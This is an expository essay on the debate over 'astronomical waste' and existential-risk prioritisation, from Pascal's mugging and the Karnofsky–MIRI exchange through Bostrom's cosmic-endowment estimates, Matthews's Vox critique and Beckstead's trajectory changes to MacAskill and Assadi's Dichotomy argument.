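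That comparison is too simple, because a bit of sensory data is a bit of evidence only if it would have been less likely under the rival hypothesis, and some rivals predict the same observations. Yudkowsky accepted elsewhere that the penalty favours one of these rivals, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation of the past run by a later civilisation. Someone in a simulation would see what we see but would have little influence over any galaxies. The penalty therefore casts doubt on whether we really live before space settlement, but not on the physics of settlement.

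The penalty also works only when the mugger's claim involves a large number of people. The LessWrong discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it doesn't apply if he threatens a single person with enormously intense suffering. It doesn't help Bostrom's Pascal either, since the mugger promises all the happy days to him. It would have to apply to days of life instead of people, much as Yudkowsky counted centuries. A later defence of sceptical priors, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, still considers them the most promising reason to refuse the mugger, but concedes that they would allow some long-shot gambles.

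William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, raised a related doubt in 2019 in the essay *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?* He measured a period's influence by how much good a given sum can do if it is spent directly then rather than invested for later. If civilisation lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, and each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is one in ten million. MacAskill thought the usual arguments for our importance were too weak to overcome such a low prior, and he took this as a reason to consider saving resources for later generations.

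Toby Ord replied that the centuries should not have equal chances. A civilisation can destroy itself only once, so the period that decides its survival will probably come early in the history it might have had. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly that we already have overwhelming evidence that we live very early, and that early times are much more likely to be influential. These replies remove much of the improbability, provided that early civilisations do face such decisions. MacAskill's argument also weakens the case for astronomical stakes less than it may seem to, since a century can have great influence without having the most.

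### Eight lives per dollar

The dispute became practical when people asked donors for money. At the Singularity Summit of 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar in expectation. She multiplied several guesses, including an 80% chance that anyone would ever build such AI and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason humanity managed it safely. She counted seven billion lives, about the number of people then alive, and treated this as a lower bound because it left out every future generation. Good international aid charities were saving a life for about $1,000, so her estimate made AI risk research about 8,000 times as cost-effective.

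Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to estimates of this kind in a blog post of August 2011, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. Very effective charities are rare. A rough calculation that appears to have found one is therefore more likely to contain a large error than an equally rough calculation with an ordinary result. Karnofsky wanted donors to combine each estimate with a prior, in this case their view of how good charities generally are. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the best guess is

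(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the prior's mean, s its standard deviation, x the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. This is an average of m and x that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The table takes a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Best guess after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
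| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, as in every row but the second, a larger estimate leads to a lower best guess. Independent evidence can reverse this. Averaging a hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 1 and brings the best guess back up to 5. Karnofsky used this calculation to explain why donors should trust their sense that an estimate is shaky, and why he preferred charities with several separate lines of evidence behind them. He did not want donors to carry it out for every charity.

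MIRI funded a long reply, published in 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had started. The reply accepted that donors should shrink noisy estimates, but argued that only an extreme prior could shrink them enough to rule out existential risk charities. In Karnofsky's example, the prior makes a value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, which nearly excludes high returns before anyone looks at a charity.

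The result also changes if the normal distribution describes the logarithm of a charity's value, which would allow a few charities to be vastly better than the rest. The expected value is then 1.65 times the median if the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, and about 270,000 times the median if it is 5.

The reply proposed a simpler test in which an estimate is either exactly right or worth nothing. Salamon's estimate of roughly ten cents per life was 10,000 times better than international aid. A donor who preferred aid would therefore have to believe that Salamon's chance of being right was below 1 in 10,000, and far lower if future generations count. The test leaves out the possibility of harm. Karnofsky had argued that MIRI's approach to AI might be dangerous, and if so, a donation could do more harm than good.

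The reply used a thought experiment to show how small a reasonable prior could be. A magical coin always lands heads if astronomical waste is real and preventable, and is otherwise fair. Someone who would be persuaded by 40 heads in a row must have started with a probability of around one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) or more. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 10⁴³ lives, and a trillionth of that is still 10³¹. This is a good argument against claiming absurd certainty, but it shows only that the stakes are probably real. A donor also needs evidence that a particular charity can affect them.

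Karnofsky replied on the forum that he had never meant to rule out high returns. His prior applied to how much better one action is than another. Suppose action A has a one in 10¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, while action B has an even chance of saving one. A looks 2 × 10²⁰ times better, but this leaves out B's indirect effects. The person saved by action B may help others, and through them may slightly affect the far future. He agreed that his adjustment did not defeat the case for existential risk charities in general, but he thought it defeated the case for those whose only argument was that even a tiny chance of success would be worth a great deal.

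The reply had included an estimate of one such indirect effect, based on the assumption that a poor country of 100 million people changes the date of space settlement by a month in total. Saving one of them would then change it by 1/1,200,000,000 of a year. If a year's delay loses about one six-billionth of the reachable galaxies, then $1 million of aid, enough to save 1,000 people, does as much for the far future as lowering existential risk by roughly one part in eight quadrillion. A competent risk charity should be able to lower the risk by more than that with the same money. But Karnofsky was thinking of more than the settlement date. Saving lives might also make societies wiser or more stable, and so reduce the risk itself, an effect that nobody in the exchange had a good way to measure.

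### How much the two sides agreed

In a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky explained to Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, why the argument had put him off. He said that when he criticised MIRI's strategy, its supporters would answer "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that this always ended the discussion. Others had pointed him to *Astronomical Waste*. He thought it absurd for a paper to conclude what was most important without considering how much money and effort was already going into it.

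Yudkowsky agreed that this matters. As a cause receives more funding, each extra dollar does less, so at some point the next dollar should go to malaria prevention. He checked Bostrom's paper during a lunch break and found nothing wrong in it, but said they would all now wish it had contained a caveat. Reducing existential risk could be the right goal even if charities devoted to it are not the best way to pursue it. Karnofsky called existential risks "a great opportunity" that had far too little funding. Muehlhauser added that Salamon no longer considered her estimate robust.

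They still disagreed about how to act when two views of the world conflict. Suppose an action saves an enormous number of future lives on one view and achieves nothing on another. Karnofsky refused to favor the first view simply because its number was larger, and he gave the two something closer to equal weight. Yudkowsky replied with a lottery whose tickets pay the buyer one dollar each but carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. Each ticket costs other people $10 on average. A person who weighed outcomes by their probability and ignored their size would buy every ticket.

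Karnofsky answered that the odds in this lottery are known, so the size of the harm should count in full. He wanted to limit only the influence of speculative probabilities. This explains why he would refuse the tickets, but it leaves open how well-founded a probability has to be before large numbers can count. He admitted that he could not formalise his method. Yudkowsky was relaxed about the problem mainly because he did not consider AI a remote danger, putting the probability above 50%.

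He had already rejected the argument that even a tiny chance is enough in a 2013 statement, which MIRI later quoted when it distanced itself from such reasoning. "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning", he wrote, including multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when discussing existential risk. Because biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all on the way, he expected that anyone who found a project with a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world could find another with a larger chance of an equally huge effect. He also objected that people who say any chance is enough no longer have to defend an estimate in a debate. He said he did not take on long-term projects with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

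Yudkowsky did not apply this to the tiny effect of a single donation. If $10 billion of research would raise the chance of a good future by ten percentage points, the average dollar would add only one in 100 billion. Individual contributions have tiny effects like this in any large effort that either succeeds or fails. He thought the reasoning would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* compares small individual contributions to voting in an election. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the same forum, uses the example of airline pilots. A pilot who skips some training will probably never face the emergency it covered, but flying is safe because thousands of people complete their training.

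A dollar for the $10 billion programme and a dollar for a scheme with a one in 100 billion chance of working have the same expected value if the prize is the same, but the evidence behind the two estimates differs. People can argue sensibly about whether a research programme would raise the odds by ten points or by one, and an error there changes the result by a factor of ten. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 billion from one in 100 trillion by thinking about a scheme they barely understand. Donors therefore have reason to trust the first estimate more than the second. This is less help to a donor who objects to long odds as such, the objection studied in formal work on fanaticism, because her own dollar will almost certainly make no difference in either case.

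## How the phrase 'astronomical stakes' spread, 2013 to 2016

In 2003 Bostrom had expressed the loss as a number of lives per second of delay. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated the total number of lives an existential catastrophe would prevent and multiplied his estimates by very small reductions in the probability of catastrophe. Critics took their largest numbers from this paper. A draft from December 2011 had a bolder title, *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*.

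### Maxipok and the sums of 2013

The paper restates Maxipok, Bostrom's 2002 rule, as advice to people acting for the good of humanity as a whole. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. People who follow the rule do not have to estimate how good each possible future would be.

Bostrom offered this as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, because there are moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. It works best if OK outcomes don't differ much in ways that people today can influence, an assumption that *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes.

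An OK outcome requires more than survival. The 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realisation" and "subsequent ruination", replacing the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is badly and permanently defective. In a subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good condition but later ruins its prospects. A future of highly intelligent but unconscious machines would therefore be a catastrophe, however many galaxies they filled.

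Bostrom's first estimate of the loss counts only lives on Earth. If a billion people at a time can live there for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. His largest estimate adds space settlement and emulated minds, which are people running as detailed simulations of human brains. It comes to 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each.

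He illustrated both with tiny reductions in risk:

- On the Earth-only estimate, he considered a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The product is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. Bostrom put it at a hundred times the value of a million lives, which is the same number.
- On the largest estimate, he allowed only a 1% chance that the figure was right and considered a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's printed figure is a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰.

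The second figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion, and correcting it would strengthen his conclusion.

Bostrom chose both reductions to show how little would be enough, not to estimate what anyone could achieve. But the Earth-only figure is already large enough to support nearly all of the argument. At the $1,000 per life that good aid charities then seemed to need, $1 billion saves a million people. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the same money does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. On the largest estimate, even after the 1% discount, the break-even reduction is one in 10⁴⁴. The extra 34 orders of magnitude matter only to someone who doubts that $1 billion could lower the risk by even one in ten billion, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate effects smaller than that.

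### The size of the cosmic endowment

Bostrom gave a fuller calculation in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. He estimated the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that probes launched from Earth could ever reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of space put the rest out of range. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10²⁰.

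For biological people, he assumed that a tenth of these stars have a planet that is or could become habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That gives 2 × 10¹⁹ planets with 10¹⁶ lives each, or roughly 10³⁵ lives. If people built rotating space habitats instead of relying on planets, he thought the total might reach 10⁴³.

Emulated minds raise it much further. A swarm of solar collectors around a star like the Sun could power about 10⁴⁷ operations per second if computers came close to the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. The calculation then runs as follows:

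- 2 × 10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second ≈ 10⁶⁷ operations per second
- 10⁶⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds, the time for which a typical star keeps shining = 10⁸⁵ operations
- 10⁸⁵ ÷ 10²⁷ operations for a century of one emulated life = 10⁵⁸ lives

*Cosmic endowment*, a page on Arbital, the site for explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives a similar calculation with different inputs. It assumes 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars and 10⁴² operations per second for each, the figure Bostrom had used in 2003. A brain with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁶ people at a time, although the page prints 10²⁵. With the printed figure, a billion years of starlight and one quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health) per year lived, the total is 4 × 10⁵⁴,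 which Arbital rounds down to "at least" 10⁵⁴. The page describes this as "extreme handwaving" and calls it doubtful that 100 operations a second could faithfully simulate a synapse.

| Estimate | Who lives, and where | Lives of a century each |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | Biological people on Earth | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Biological people on planets of other stars | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Biological people in space habitats | 10⁴³ |
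| Bostrom, 2013 | Emulated minds | 10⁵² |
| Arbital | Emulated minds | 4 × 10⁵² |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Emulated minds | 10⁵⁸ |

Most of the gap between Arbital's total and the one in *Superintelligence* arises because the book assumes 100,000 times more computing power per star. The gap between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵⁸ depends mainly on what kind of people there will be and how they will live, so better telescopes would not narrow it. All six figures describe what physics and engineering might permit. Calculating an expected number of lives from any of them also requires the probability that a surviving civilisation would choose to fill space with people, and that their lives would be good.

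Bostrom addressed the last point by imagining all the happiness in a single life as one teardrop of joy. The tears from 10⁵⁸ lives could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He added that we had better "make sure these truly are tears of joy". By now the argument concerned whether humanity would get a good future at all, and no longer included the seconds lost to delay.

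### From waste to stakes

People kept using the term "astronomical waste" after the emphasis had changed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, those who cite it in support of longtermism usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion into space, not the loss from delay. The page's examples include Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct; Wei Dai, who asked in the title of a 2014 LessWrong post whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe was too small to care about; and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote in a 2019 post that extinction would be an "astronomical waste".

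This shift in meaning can cause confusion, because the value lost through delay is a reason to hurry, while the value lost through permanent failure is a reason to put safety first. Bostrom is partly responsible, since he named his 2003 paper after the loss from delay, which he then told utilitarians to treat as secondary. Someone who knows only the title could easily mistake the paper for a plea to settle space quickly.

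The Forum's page recommends keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay and using "astronomical stakes" for what a catastrophe would destroy. It cites two talks for the second phrase, one by Bostrom in 2015 and Robert Wiblin's *Making sense of long-term indirect effects* in August 2016. Both spoke at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series.

Bostrom gave his talk at the 2015 San Francisco conference. EA Global's page for it, *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes* (2015), gives its subject as "the opportunity costs of delayed technological development", the subtitle of the 2003 paper. The Forum still files the talk under "Astronomical waste".

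According to an AI-generated abstract on Pablo Stafforini's website, Bostrom argued in *Astronomical stakes* (2015) that reducing existential risk should be the overriding priority for effective altruists, because the cosmic endowment is finite but enormous. He considered objections from infinite ethics, which asks how to compare actions if the universe already contains infinite value, and from the possibility that we live in a simulation. He ended by calling for varied approaches to existential risk, including AI safety research and what he calls macro-strategy.

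According to the abstract, he also suggested that handing out bed nets could be highly effective at reducing existential risk. A machine-written summary is poor evidence for such a surprising claim. He may only have meant that the indirect effects of bed nets on existential risk could matter more than their direct effects, which would follow from his premises.

Niel Bowerman used the same title in Melbourne that year. He was a physicist by training and assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. *Niel Bowerman: Astronomical stakes* (2015) covered pandemics and superintelligence as threats to a vast future. Losses from delay hardly mattered to his argument, so "stakes" suited it better than "waste".

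### The Vox article of 2015

Outside the movement, many people first met these numbers in an article by Dylan Matthews, a reporter at the news site Vox, who attended the same conference as Bostrom. It was held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, according to NextBillion's reprint of the article's opening, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews admired effective altruism for its work on global health and farm animals. He was taken aback to find that most people at the conference wanted to talk about AI, as he recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Bostrom and Elon Musk sat on the main panel with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI.

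Matthews's article began with smaller figures, which Boing Boing (2015) repeated. It said that about 108 billion people have lived so far, and that if humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about three quadrillion. Everyone who had lived by 2015 would then make up 0.0036% of all humans ever to live. Matthews next quoted Bostrom's 10⁵² lives and the example with one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, including the printed result, which is ten billion times too small. His paraphrase made the result smaller still. Bostrom had written that the reduction was worth a hundred billion *times* as much as a billion lives, but Matthews wrote that it would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people.

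Matthews linked this reasoning to a remark he had heard from people worried about existential risk, that ending world poverty would be a "rounding error". When he questioned their priorities, a common response was that even a tiny increase in the chance that 10⁵² people would exist must save more lives than poverty reduction ever could. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reproduces his answer, in which a wizard says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you put the chance that he is right far below one in a quadrillion, the expected gain is 10³² lives, so by the same reasoning you should pay. Matthews recognised this as Pascal's mugging, the puzzle about absurd promises that Yudkowsky had posed in 2007.

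Matthews wasn't the first to make the comparison that year. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) had already accused people worried about superintelligence of the same fallacy. It criticized a weaker claim, that even a very improbable disaster deserves *some* brainpower if it could kill everyone. That claim is much easier to defend than the one Matthews heard, which put existential risk ahead of all work on poverty.

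Matthews also accused the movement of bias. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) highlighted his complaint that people with computer science degrees had convinced one another that research in their own subject would do the most good. He also suspected that AI safety work might bring the feared catastrophe closer by adding to AI research.

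### Invented probabilities

Matthews's main objection to the arithmetic was that the probabilities in it were "literally just made up". If giving $1,000 to MIRI cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, and 10⁵² lives were at stake, the donation would save an expected 10³⁵ lives. If it cut the chance by a far smaller amount, the expected benefit could be a minute fraction of one life. He thought nobody understood the risk well enough to tell which was right.

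Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, replied with *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) two days after the article appeared. He read the smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶ and said that nobody should ever use a probability that small. To illustrate, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sucks the researcher into the air, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his corpse, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping must think it ten times less likely to help than this chain of events is to happen.

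Alexander argued more broadly that rough numbers can settle a question if even large errors in them would not change the answer. He borrowed an example from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. An average doctor might save four years of healthy life per year through medical work, while a tenth of the doctor's salary, given to a good charity, might save 300. Either number could easily be wrong, but the estimate for medical work would have to be too low by a factor of 75 for the two to be equal. Alexander thought Bostrom's case had a far larger margin for error. He also noted that we know the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly precisely and that it is much higher than 10⁻⁶⁶, so the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on guesses about AI.

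Alexander is right that 10⁻⁶⁶ is an absurd estimate of the chance that a donation helps. But a donor needs to know the net effect, which is the chance that the money prevents a disaster minus the chance that it causes one. Suppose each chance is about one in a billion. The difference could be one in a trillion, close to zero, or negative, even though no single event in the story is particularly improbable. Matthews could have built this objection from his worry that safety research could speed up dangerous AI. It is a better argument than the one he based on a tiny probability, and the tornado story does not answer it.

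Ryan Carey defended AI safety work on this point too. In Carey (2015), *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, he replied that the field also included forecasting, strategy and talking to politicians, and that it would be odd if all of these made matters worse. The field's main aim for years had been to speed up safety research relative to capabilities research. This makes it less likely that the field as a whole does net harm, though a particular project still could.

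Carey also accused Matthews of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI was possible and whether it could overpower people. Carey thought someone unsure about such questions should give probabilities nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. His argument is fair when applied to whether the danger is real, but it does not apply to the effect of $1,000, because someone with no idea whether the money will help has no reason to put the chance near one half.

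Carey used small numbers to answer the charge that the movement overvalues unborn people. He argued that if each of the next dozen generations is as large as ours and counts for only a tenth as much, together they still count for 1.2 times as much as everyone now alive. He credited Yudkowsky with the underlying idea that future people need only matter within some reasonable factor of present ones. On this view, the argument does not depend on figures like 10⁵².

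### What Bostrom meant by "low"

MIRI published its own answer a few hours before a later conference in the series opened in Oxford. It objected to a common way of sorting causes by probability, which rates poverty as high, animal suffering as medium and global catastrophe as low. MIRI considered a disaster from AI highly probable if nobody worked to prevent it, and based its case for funding on that view. If it had thought the risk very unlikely, it would have turned to other urgent research. It told effective altruists who strongly disagreed about the future of AI to work on something else rather than donate "just in case".

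The statement then qualified "high" by saying that a catastrophe was highly probable if AI research kept to its current course, but much less probable if the field took up safety work alongside its other aims. MIRI wanted to work on problems that are likely to end badly if ignored but much less likely to if people work on them. This excludes disasters that are improbable or unavoidable. MIRI told donors that a gift was like a monthly payment into a child's college fund, since such payments add up in a way that lottery tickets do not.

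Part of the quarrel came from Bostrom's remark on the conference panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took this as an admission that the risk itself was remote. When MIRI asked him, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any given member of the audience would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential election campaign. Carey quoted a similar comparison by Wiblin, who put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Few people would dismiss campaigning as Pascalian because of those odds. Wiblin could base his estimate on vote totals and the number of active campaigners, but there were no comparable records for AI.

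Bostrom's explanation is consistent with his 2013 paper, which reported that people who had studied existential risk typically put it at 10% to 20% for this century. The tiny fractions in the same paper were hypothetical reductions in that risk, not estimates of its size.

If the risk is as high as MIRI believed, the size of the distant future matters much less. Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the chance of everyone's death by a hundredth of a percentage point. If we count only the seven billion or so people alive in 2015, the research would save 700,000 lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on aid at $1,000 per life would save a million. If we also count Carey's dozen generations, at a tenth of full weight, the research would save about 1.5 million, more than the aid. The comparison still depends on counting future people, but the next few centuries are enough, even if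 no one ever settles other stars.

Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on the Pascalian argument or use it very often, but Matthews reported hearing it all weekend. Both may have been right, since the movement's leading writers had disowned the argument while many of their supporters still used it. MIRI supporters had earlier given Karnofsky the same argument in reply. Bostrom's paper also contained a memorable sentence for supporters to repeat, which paired a vast number with a billionth of a billionth.

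*Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), a conciliatory response by another group of effective altruists, recommended the article and agreed that the movement should take its criticisms seriously. It rejected the remark about poverty, even on longtermist grounds. Less hunger and disease would let people become better educated and more productive, and the authors expected this to reduce conflict and raise living standards permanently, which is "hardly a 'rounding error'". They did not estimate how much such gains would change the probability of a good long-term future, although the ranking depends on the size of that change if Bostrom's figures are used.

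Matthews has since changed his mind about AI. In his April 2026 essay, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss a technology that barely existed in 2015. He had trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything so important, and had distrusted arguments that required several leaps of imagination. He now takes surprising predictions from the people he met that weekend much more seriously, though he doesn't accept all of them. He adds that they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and still do.

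In the essay, Matthews concedes that he underestimated the chance that AI would transform the world, but he does not retract his wizard example. MIRI had asked people to judge its case on that chance, so rapid progress in AI strengthens the case by making the danger more probable. It does not support the people who told him in 2015 that the probability hardly mattered.

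## Whether avoiding catastrophe is all that counts, 2013 to 2026

Bostrom's figures support the claim that the far future matters far more than the present, but they do not show that ensuring humanity's survival is the only way to affect that future. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised this objection in 2013 while accepting most of the astronomical waste argument.

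### Beckstead's amendment

Beckstead began by distinguishing three kinds of good that an action can do. Curing a child's blindness has a fairly quick and predictable benefit, which he called a proximate benefit. It may also speed up development, if the child later helps her country's economy grow slightly faster. Finally, an action may cause a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the long-term future is. Edison's light bulb mainly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented it later. The United States Constitution changed the trajectory, because its framers could easily have written something different and it has been hard to alter since.

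Beckstead counted averting an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. (A forum post, *Past and future trajectory changes*, uses the term only for lasting improvements of other kinds.) Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up development, but not with smaller trajectory changes. Beckstead set out the argument like this:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
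2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If maximising potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, the best action depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
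6. Therefore the best action depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead doubted step 5, which holds only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to improve the long-term future. Bostrom had not shown that. Extinction would be a far bigger loss than slightly worse social norms, but a donor also needs to know how much effort already goes into each problem and how much further effort would achieve. Beckstead therefore rewrote steps 4 to 6 to refer to changing humanity's trajectory instead of reducing existential risk. The new conclusion is more likely to be true, since it covers existential risk and any other lasting change, but it gives less guidance.

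Even a small trajectory change could be worth a great deal. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's value at each moment as the height of a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. He thinks the future might contain a billion centuries, and that an average century might be a billion times as valuable as the present one. Even if only one of these is true, raising the whole curve by one part in a million would add as much value as a thousand centuries like ours.

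In a follow-up article, Beckstead argued that trajectory changes should also matter to people who see no value in creating extra lives. He used a case of Parfit's in which a community depletes its resources, and people live slightly better for two centuries but much worse after that. Because of the non-identity problem, this harms nobody, but most people still think the community should have conserved. He added that conserving for a hundred times as many people seems a hundred times as important. If that proportion holds for astronomical numbers, improving the lives of future people outweighs any short-term benefit. He had no proof that it does hold, but he saw no good reason why it wouldn't.

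He thought all this favoured broad efforts, such as better education, science and political institutions, over targeted ones such as deflecting an asteroid. People can list the largest existential risks and study each one. Small trajectory changes are too numerous for that, and few are foreseeable. He wrote that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He concluded that plans for improving the trajectory should not depend on specific predictions.

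Unpredictability supports this conclusion but also complicates it, because if nobody can foresee which changes will last, it is also hard to foresee whether they will be good. Broad efforts then have positive expected value only if wiser and better-educated societies tend to leave better legacies. That is plausible, but Beckstead admitted that estimating the size of such effects would be extremely hard, and he did not claim to have settled the choice.

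### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom wrote that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, until all that is left is "do what is best", which nobody can dispute or use. He argued that finding a useful principle requires looking at the world as well as at concepts.

Bostrom then pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term covers getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible futures vary smoothly in value. Extinction fits the sharp division well. He also mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get ever closer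 to the best possible course.

The last point could defeat much of Beckstead's case. Suppose two civilisations begin settling space, one with crueller laws than the other. If the crueller one reforms within ten thousand years, its bad laws spoil at most a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, but if it never reforms, they spoil all of it.

Bostrom also conceded that global values and the ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and make the long-term outcome better or worse by degrees. He added that Maxipok doesn't require direct methods, so someone who follows the rule could still fund education if that were the best way to reduce existential risk. Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question. He argued that unless people can be highly confident of it, the astronomical waste argument alone cannot justify prioritizing existential risk reduction over other trajectory changes.

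### A world government that costs too much

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned this exchange into a formal argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026. They define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to one of two figures, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing people do can move it to any other figure.

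To show what depends on Dichotomy, they split the value of an action x into two parts. The comparison is with a baseline b, in which the person wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The gain in expected value is then

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

If the future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, this is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b with PₓK_b subtracted and added back. The first term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the gain from making a surviving future better.

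Their main example is a choice about whether to form a strong world government. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. The table gives the future without a world government a value of 100 and leaves out all other risks.

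| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 point, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 points. The government therefore causes a net loss of 4 points, although Maxipok recommends it.

The result depends on how long the danger lasts. The two choices would be equally good if the total risk were 5%. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in every century and only a world government could stop them, the chance of surviving six centuries without a world government would be about 94%, so the government would be the better choice. The counterexample still works because it stipulates a total risk of 1%. But anyone facing this choice in practice would have to estimate how long each problem would last.

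Dichotomy would rule out such a case, because no civilisation could end up 5% below the best. If people can affect the chance of catastrophe, and good futures differ very little in value compared with the gap between good and bad, nearly all the value of the best actions must come from preventing catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi therefore looked for reasons to believe that no futures fall between the good and the bad.

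### Would good civilisations converge?

Bostrom's idea of an optimal track would make Dichotomy true if, for instance, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

They object to it by imagining an immortal dictator with power over everyone. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Society would then follow the dictator's preferences, which could be anything from wonderful to terrible. Competition between cultures wouldn't correct this, since the dictator has no competitors.

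Extreme wealth might still produce convergence. Suppose the satisfaction people get from spending on themselves grows with the logarithm of the amount, while each unit they spend on doing good adds a thousandth of a unit of satisfaction. They will spend 1,000 units on themselves however rich they are, so with a billion units they will spend 99.9999% on doing good, even though they care about it only weakly.

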